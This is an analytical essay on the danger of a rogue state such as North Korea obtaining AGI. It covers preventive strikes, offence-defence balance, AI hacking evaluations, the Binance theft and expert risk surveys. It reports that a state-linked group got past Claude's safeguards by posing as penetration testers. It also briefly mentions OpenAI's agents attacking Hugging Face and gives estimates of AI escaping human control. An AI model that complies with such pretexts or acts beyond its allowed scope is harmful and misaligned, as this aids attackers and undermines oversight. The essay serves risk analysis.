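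In 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones. Lieber and Press write that the fear that Iraq would pass such weapons to terrorists was a core justification for the war. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam had been vague about what weapons he had, partly because he wanted Iran to fear him. The war and the violence that followed killed around 200,000 civilians by counts of documented deaths, far more than Iraq and Syria killed with chemical weapons, and some survey estimates are several times higher.

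Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, and Bush partly credited the Iraq war. But Preble pointed out that Iran and North Korea had not given in, and he cited the argument that seeking nuclear weapons was a logical response to American policy. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials have referred to his fate ever since.

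Iran had a real nuclear programme, unlike Iraq. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and far beyond what power stations need. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel attacked on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. International inspectors then lost track of the enriched uranium. In 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again. In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, Waltz had warned that an attacker must be ready to repeat a strike or occupy the country unless the strike destroys the country's ability to restart its programme.

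The attacks badly damaged Iran's nuclear facilities and may have left it further from a bomb. They may also have persuaded its leaders, and others, that a state without nuclear weapons isn't safe. It will take years to find out which effect was larger. Narang and Sagan, writing before these wars, thought that stopping the programmes of Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya had perhaps disrupted the world more than the arrival of new nuclear powers had.

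The rule for a preventive strike given earlier, strike if *p* × *L* > *C*, helps explain why attackers choose weak states. *C*, what the attacker would lose by striking, is enormous when the target is China, because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. For Iraq it looked small. If *L*, the loss the attacker fears, is 100 and *C* is only 2, a 3% chance (*p*) that the danger is real is enough to justify a war. With AGI, *L* would look larger still, and *p* would be very hard to estimate because a stolen model can fit on a few disks, whereas inspectors in Iraq had buildings to search.

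One thing might restrain an attacker. A strike is worth making only if it removes the danger, so the left side of the rule should also include *r*, the chance that it does:

strike if p × L × r > C

In the same example, if bombing had only a one in ten chance of eliminating every copy of a stolen model, *p* would have to exceed 20% before a strike made sense. But a frightened government might respond to a low *r* by planning a bigger attack, such as occupying the country, which is the surest way to find hidden copies.

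In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site. The American commander in South Korea, General Gary Luck, reportedly estimated that the resulting war could kill a million people, even though North Korea is not known to have had a usable nuclear weapon at the time. By most estimates it now has dozens. A mistaken report that North Korea had stolen an AGI could prompt the United States to attack, and the war could be catastrophic even if Kim Jong Un had no AGI and would have been deterred from using one if he had.

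## How much harm a state behind the leaders could do

If threats failed to deter a rogue state, it might use an AGI against countries that have newer models and far more chips to run them on. How badly it could hurt them depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend against the same attack. If attacking takes far fewer resources, an old model in a poor country could do enormous damage to a rich country with a new one. The attack will probably fail if defending takes fewer.

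### Biology, software and conventional war

The balance favours the attacker most in biology because, as Amodei points out, health services have to detect a spreading pathogen and then treat or vaccinate huge numbers of people in a hurry. If 100 people caught a virus and the number of cases doubled every three days, simple arithmetic would have everyone on Earth infected in under 80 days. (Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home or become immune.)

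Better AI on the defending side might shorten only part of the response. In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Nearly all of that time went on trials and manufacturing, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days. Amodei wants defences in place beforehand, such as early-warning systems, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, and better protective equipment. But he doesn't expect too much of them, and thinks keeping people from getting the weapons will remain the main protection for now.

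He is more hopeful about hacking, where he thinks defence could keep up with AI attacks, and perhaps overtake them, with proper investment. A newer model helps the defender more if it finds the same flaws as the attacker's model. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, of which the defender's new model finds 95 and the rogue state's older model could find 60. If the new model finds everything the old one would have found, the state has no flaws left to exploit. If each model finds flaws at random, the state can expect to find three of the remaining five, and one may be enough for an attack.

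A patch also protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. In April hackers published a tool that exploited the flaw, reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. In May a program called WannaCry used the tool to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. If they were right, a state far behind the leaders did this damage with a tool apparently stolen from one of them, against people who had not installed a patch released two months earlier.

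Conventional war depends much more on industry. The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* puts one theft of $6.36 billion at nearly 20% of North Korea's annual economic output, which implies an economy of a little over $32 billion. South Korea's is more than 50 times as large. An AGI might design an excellent drone for North Korea, but South Korea could design one too and build far more.

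Cheap weapons can offset some of this difference. An Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a Patriot missile that might shoot it down costs about $4 million. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Kim, the Seoul professor, regards mass-produced drones as central to North Korea's military use of AI, and cites a warning that its personnel could learn to make long-range drones at a Russian factory. Drone swarms could kill many people in Seoul, but they wouldn't let North Korea win a long war against a richer country that was also making drones.

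### How many agents a small state could run

The number of AI agents that a state can run at once depends on its chips:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each agent uses 50, about 15 times as fast as people talk. These numbers are invented, and real ones vary widely with model size.

| Owner | Chips | Agents at once |
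|---|---|---|
| Rogue state with 1,000 old graphics cards | Equivalent of 50 | 1,000 |
| Rogue state with smuggled chips | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Leading AI company | 500,000 | 10 million |

The last row is consistent with Amodei's expectation that a leading developer could run millions of copies. A state with 5,000 chips would have only a hundredth as many agents, but that is still far more than the thousands of human hackers North Korea is thought to employ.

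For some purposes, it doesn't matter how many more agents the leaders have. If a regime used 100,000 agents to watch its own 26 million people, each agent would have to follow 260 of them, which seems feasible because agents work so fast and can run around the clock. Foreign governments couldn't easily prevent this, even with ten million agents.

Other purposes require only one success, and Bostrom's formula for many holders of a weapon also applies to many agents. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding what the state needs, a state with 100,000 agents is almost certain to succeed, and ten million agents would hardly improve its chances. If each agent's chance is one in ten million, 100,000 agents have a 1% chance of success and ten million have a 63% chance. A small state therefore does best at problems that are too hard for people but within reach of a modest number of AI agents.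 The formula overstates the state's chances, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Generous and colleagues call this kind of search "scientific strip-mining". They estimate that a team of half a dozen mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each promising idea about how to break a code, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. This works when answers can be checked quickly and cheaply. A codebreaker can try a new method on a computer, but a weapons designer usually has to build something and test it. A country that can afford to build only three designs gains little from having a hundred thousand, so a poor state would probably gain most from AGI in mathematics and software.

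The importance of numbers varies from one harm to another:

| Harm | What it mainly requires | How much the leaders' larger numbers would help the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | One working pathogen | Little, unless defences were already in place |
| Theft by hacking | One way into each target | A good deal, if targets install repairs |
| National blackout lasting months | Many break-ins, repeated as engineers restore power | A great deal |
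| Permanent dictatorship at home | Enough agents for the population | Hardly at all |
| Conquest of another country | Factories, troops and supplies | Probably enough to prevent it |

### How well AI can hack

Defenders are at the greatest disadvantage in biology, but the best evidence of what AI can already do comes from hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, which it estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. In May AISI reported that a newer version had completed the first network in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten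 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. Solving the second network is better evidence of improvement. For a state behind the leaders, GPT-5.5's result may matter most, because a second company had matched Mythos Preview's original score within about a month. If open-weight models lag by the four to seven months that AISI measured on hacking tasks, any government could download a model with similar ability by about the end of 2026.

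Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real company, whose staff might notice the break-in and disconnect the machines. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* cautions that three successes in ten are an incomplete measure of the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is mildly reassuring about rented models, whose suppliers can refuse requests and close accounts, but it is weaker evidence about a stolen copy with no safeguards, used by a government that has been hacking for decades.

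### How governments have used AI in attacks

The best-documented case of a state using AI agents to hack involves a great power. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that they were testing a client's defences.

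The method didn't require the resources of a great power. The group rented a commercial model and connected it to ordinary hacking tools, many of them free. The operation also had weaknesses that would be a problem for any state. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results, and Anthropic eventually noticed the group and closed its accounts.

North Korea's documented use of AI has mostly been for fraud. According to 38 North, its remote workers began using fake faces and voices, including women's, more often in late 2025, along with software that hides background noise during job interviews. Its hackers use AI to write and debug malicious code and to make fraudulent emails more convincing. Kim adds that Microsoft reported in October 2026 that two groups linked to North Korea had used Artex, an open-source system of AI agents for security work, in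 cyberattacks.

All this makes North Korean hackers faster and harder to recognise, but no one has shown that AI lets them do anything they couldn't do before. 38 North notes that they had succeeded for years without relying heavily on AI, and expects AI to increase the scale and sophistication of their attacks.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) also blames North Korea. Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

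The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives the company's account. In June an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered file. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned about his job and his colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a coding exercise that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of those engineers had permission to put new software on the company's systems, and nine days later the hackers used his access to drain the wallets.

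The AI known to have played a part in the break-in therefore belonged to the victim. Whether the hackers used AI themselves is less certain. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe the hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. An investigator quoted by The Straits Times infers from the group's new techniques that it uses AI heavily. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era* that analysts saw thousands of rapid transactions, which suggested that software was laundering the money. But automation needn't involve AI, and one analyst noted that North Korean groups are usually much faster at moving stolen funds and avoiding freezes than they were in this case. Joshua Saxe of the AI security firm Abundant Security thought that North Korea had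 hackers who "could have done this pre-A.I."

Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* describes the company's findings as preliminary, so later evidence may show that AI played a larger part. The theft is good evidence that a poor state can profit from hacking, but it is still unclear how much AI helped.

The theft is also a clear example of harm that doesn't require many attackers or many successful attacks. The Straits Times reports that the unit blamed for it may have only a dozen or so members. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, but the hackers needed only one to work. Defenders could limit the damage afterwards, however. According to the US Department of Justice, the United States has helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion.

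Nobody is known to have died, and $6.3 billion is far from a catastrophe. The money may matter more than the method because it could buy chips. At roughly $40,000 each, 5,000 chips would cost $200 million, and the roughly $3.4 billion still unrecovered in late November would cover that 17 times. The regime would still have to launder the money and find a willing seller.

### States that already have terrible weapons

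North Korea could probably kill a million people with its nuclear warheads, without AI. Some people therefore argue that AGI would add much less to its capabilities than to those of a cult or a lone attacker. Amodei gives a related reason to worry more about individuals. People who can make a plague are usually educated, have a career to lose, and rarely want to kill millions. AI could give the same ability to people who do want to. A government can already order its scientists to make weapons, so AI changes less for it.

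Whether AGI would help a novice or a state more in making a biological weapon depends on the measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI raises a novice's chance of making a working weapon from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and a state programme's chance from 50% to 90%. The novice becomes 100 times as likely to succeed, and the state less than twice as likely. But the state's chance rises by 40 percentage points and the novice's by about a tenth of a point, so about 400 novices would have to make serious attempts to add as many expected weapons as the one state. The rise in percentage points is the relevant measure for total risk. The comparison also depends on motives, because a state would be less likely than a determined terrorist to use the weapon.

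AGI might also make possible weapons that no state has now, in which case existing arsenals would be a poor guide to how much harm it could add. Amodei's most frightening example is mirror life. The molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and scientists might one day make bacteria whose molecules have the opposite handedness. Other organisms might be unable to digest or break down these bacteria, which could spread without limit and in the worst case destroy all life on Earth. In 2024, a group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria and concluded that it could plausibly be done within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might work out how to make them much sooner.

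No ruler who wanted to live would release mirror bacteria deliberately, but a regime without nuclear weapons might want them as a threat and then release them by accident. Amodei also worries about pathogens that mainly harm people of a particular ancestry. These would remove one reason for a state not to start a pandemic, the danger to its own people. North Korea could hardly use one against South Koreans, though, because they have the same ancestry as its own people.

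Weapons that are hard to trace could change a state's behaviour more. Generous and colleagues give the example of biological weapons that cause no illness until long after their release. North Korea can't fire a nuclear missile anonymously, which is a large part of why deterrence has worked. If AGI gave it a way to kill on a similar scale without being identified, it would have an option that its nuclear arsenal doesn't provide.

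It is doubtful whether a state behind the leaders would find such weapons. A leader with 100 times as many agents would probably find them sooner if it looked, and could then start work on a defence. But it might not look, or it might keep what it found secret from the countries that most needed to prepare. Generous and colleagues say that no theory can predict what 100,000 agents working together on a supercomputer would discover, and they want the United States to run such searches itself so that it isn't taken by surprise.

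### What a lead of a few months is worth

Generous and colleagues think that a lead of several months in AI capabilities could give one country a massive strategic advantage. If so, a rogue state months behind would lose any contest between its AI and a leader's. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can stop AI-driven drones and hackers, but defenders against this state would have more powerful AI than it did. Someone who believes that small leads are decisive should therefore worry more about the leaders than about a state behind them.

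The difficulty is that some attacks, such as releasing a pathogen, don't require the attacker to beat anyone's AI. A state that is always six months behind still becomes able to carry them out, six months late. What the defenders gain is time, and a defence is ready before the attack if:

D < L + A

Here *D* is how long the defence takes to develop and install, *L* is how far the attacker lags behind the leader, and *A* is how long the attacker needs to turn the ability into an attack. Suppose *L* is six months and *A* is one month for a cyberattack, which gives defenders seven months. A company that updates its software within a month is safe from the flaws the new model has found, but a power station that replaces its control computers every ten years is not. For a pathogen, *A* might be two years, which gives defenders two and a half years. That could be enough time to stockpile masks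 but not to install air disinfection in most public buildings.

Military equipment can take much longer to build or modify. Generous and colleagues note that construction of America's first *Columbia*-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads usually take a decade. If AI made it possible to defeat the submarines, a six-month lead would be too short to replace them. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different means of retaliation ready so that no single discovery could defeat them all, though they admit this might start an arms race.

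A lead also helps defenders only if they use it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it made sensible use of its head start by starting an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. But the companies and hospitals that were slow to install Microsoft's patch in 2017 may also be slow to install new ones.

One of the earlier examples cut the harm a rogue state could do to a tenth if it got AGI late, on the assumption that everyone defending against it would have AGI too. A tenth may be reasonable for hacking and is probably too high for conquest, but it is much too low for a pandemic unless the defences are in place before the pathogen is released.

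A rogue state could also attack a country that was not ahead of it in AI. North Korea's hackers have done best against cryptocurrency exchanges, which are often much easier to rob than large banks. A regime with AGI could similarly pick a country with old software and few specialists. The leaders could protect such a country by sharing their best models, but they might not always be willing to. The US government's June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models, for example, made no exception for allies.

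## How experts and forecasters rate the threats

Three surveys published in 2026 covered catastrophic risks from AI, but none asked whether a rogue state with AGI would be more dangerous than a great power, an AI company or a terrorist group. They asked mainly about kinds of harm, so using their results to rank actors requires additional assumptions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

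*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted from 30 April to 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of a regular panel survey, conducted from 19 May to 10 June. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

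### What each survey counted as a catastrophe

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy | September 2030 | Mean of 21.5% for the highest of the 24 risks |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI causes more than 10 million deaths | 2050 | 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more |
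| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters, 35% for the public |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | Median expert: 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |

The Delphi study's threshold for deaths is the same as the one used here, but its threshold for financial losses is much easier to reach. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to more than $100 billion without any deaths, although AI is responsible for only part of it. Even if governments and companies took sensible precautions, the Delphi experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe,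 including the risk of AI working less well for some groups than for others. It is hard to see how that could kill a million people by 2030, so some experts were probably thinking of financial losses or damage to rights.

The Delphi study's 21.5% and the forecasting panel's much lower figures are estimates of different risks, because the two used different thresholds for a catastrophe. The median expert on the panel gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, by 2030, even with rapid progress. The Delphi study's threshold was only a million deaths, or large enough losses without any deaths.

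Many of the Delphi answers may be about AI that falls short of AGI, because the median national security practitioner expected AGI-like systems in 2032, two years after the study's deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario is more relevant because it assumes that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, compared with 2% if AI remained only a capable assistant.

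### Weapons, power and races

Saeri and colleagues asked for each estimate twice. The first assumed that governments and companies took no further precautions specific to AI, and the second that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The figures are mean chances of a catastrophe by September 2030, with 95% intervals in brackets where the study's main results give them:

| Risk | No further precautions | With precautions |
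|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI could do through misuse, by accident or in pursuit of its own aims. An AI that helped someone make a plague could belong in either category.

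Precautions lowered the estimate for competitive dynamics, the danger that rivals in a race release unsafe systems, by more than half, the largest drop of the four risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher estimates had more room to fall, but this can't fully explain the result because competitive dynamics started with the lowest estimate. The experts may think races are easier to restrain than the concentration of power, whose estimate fell by only about seven points.

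Two of these categories are defined partly by who is involved: power centralisation concerns groups that own or can use powerful AI systems, and competitive dynamics concerns developers or "state-like actors" in a race. Both dangers come mainly from the leaders in AI, and North Korea isn't in the race. The panel thought each danger was nearly as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and hacking by everyone in the world.

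This gives some support to people who fear the leaders most, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. Power centralisation also includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so an expert could have rated it catastrophic because of economic losses without expecting anyone to seize power. The two estimates also can't be added together, because a race might lead to one company or country dominating.

Experts each estimated only the risks in their own field. When all of them could choose their top three concerns from the whole list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most popular choices.

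### Who the adversaries are

The American practitioners ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse came first, with 72% including it, followed by automated disinformation with 51%. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI and security flaws in AI systems tied for third at 39%.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons as examples of "adversarial misuse", but they don't define the term or name an adversary. An American official might call China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or a terrorist group an adversary, and the 72% could include people thinking of any of them. In discussing this result, the survey report turns to competition with China and Chinese help for Russian drones. This suggests which adversaries the researchers had in mind, but the respondents may have been thinking of others.

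The wording also leaves out some of the actors in the comparison. The US government and American AI companies are not normally adversaries of the United States, so respondents who feared them had to express that some other way. Some apparently did when the researchers asked about firm limits on AI. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance was the least popular limit, but 52% still supported it.

Other answers suggest that these practitioners worry about great powers and accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Far more expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China (54%) than to reduce it (7%). The 42 who answered the section on nuclear weapons most feared a launch caused by error. One feared that a weaker state would build an AI-enabled "dead hand", which launches nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders are killed, and that it would malfunction.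 Few other answers come close to describing a rogue state.

Accidents also rank high in the Forecasting Research Institute's results. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, and deliberate human weaponization of AI ranked lower, in a group with transport accidents.

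Deliberate attacks might still account for a much larger share of the worst events, even if they account for a small share of all the events the panel was asked to imagine. A software error could easily kill 50 people in a hospital or on a railway, but it would be much harder for one to kill a million, as a deliberately released pathogen could.

### Loss of control

Gradually ceding agency to AI, which tied for third among the practitioners' threats, is a slow form of loss of control. The practitioners separately estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, but the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%, so there was little consensus. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary, also titled *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), describes this event as one in which people have no way to regain control.

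87% of respondents gave this at least a 10% chance. Yet only 26% gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing more than 10 million deaths by 2050, even though that question covered a longer period. So most of them must believe people could lose control of AI without a disaster on that scale. Soares and Yudkowsky, who expect uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, would disagree, though the respondents may have had much weaker systems in mind. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17% without further precautions and 9% with them, slightly below their figures for weapons.

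None of the three surveys reflects July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The practitioners' survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack, and the other two finished earlier. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling readers to keep this timing in mind. Respondents might well rate loss of control higher now.

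### What the answers imply about rogue states

The practitioners came closest to comparing actors in their comments on chemical and biological weapons, a section that only 25 people answered. Some thought the main threat was small non-state groups, and others thought it was state programmes large enough to turn a pathogen into a weapon. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say how many held each view, and "state programmes" could mean Russia's as easily as North Korea's.

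The Delphi study's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't show this disagreement either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category runs from national weapons programmes to lone individuals using ordinary AI tools. An expert who attributes 15 of the 21 percentage points to rogue states would therefore give the same answer as one who attributes a single point to them. The estimate also measures total risk rather than conditional risk.

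The experts did rate some actors directly, but for responsibility. They gave the highest scores to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that make the rules. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that responsibility combined an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the experts considered an actor the most dangerous. An expert who feared North Korean theft of model weights above everything else could still give AI companies the highest score, because they are the ones who can protect the weights.

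The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about these countries, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight would also be classed as authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

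That figure is high, and Amodei also worries about this outcome, ranking democracies second on his list of actors to fear. But it is not an estimate of catastrophe, because a country can become authoritarian and later recover, or become authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI. No corresponding question covered what an already authoritarian country, such as North Korea, would do with the same technology.

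### How far to trust the estimates

All respondents to the practitioners' survey were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for the US government. A Chinese or Iranian panel would presumably have a different adversary in mind. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and respondents' referrals, so the survey probably attracted people already interested in AI risk. It was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

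Among these practitioners, 70% of those who answered the question said AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons or would do so within two or three years. This agreement may not extend to other specialists. According to Mauro, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the survey's launch event that she found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

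The Delphi panel was more international, but 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. Some had volunteered, and experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Panel members were also estimating the dangers they had chosen to study. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but it has no obvious reason to want rogue states ranked high or low, and Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

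The three surveys are not fully independent. Two of the four people who wrote the report on the practitioners work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and Tkeshelashvili is also a co-author of the Delphi paper. If the surveys agree, that may be partly because the same people discussed the questions.

Forecasters also have a poor record of predicting how fast AI will improve. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

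Governments may also be moving faster than forecasters expect. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered restrictions on two of Anthropic's models. The order came close to meeting the panel's definition but didn't, because both models had already been released.

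These mistakes were about the speed of events, not the harm AI would do. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, since none has happened. But the panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 would be five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, so a forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will progress will probably underestimate the danger too.
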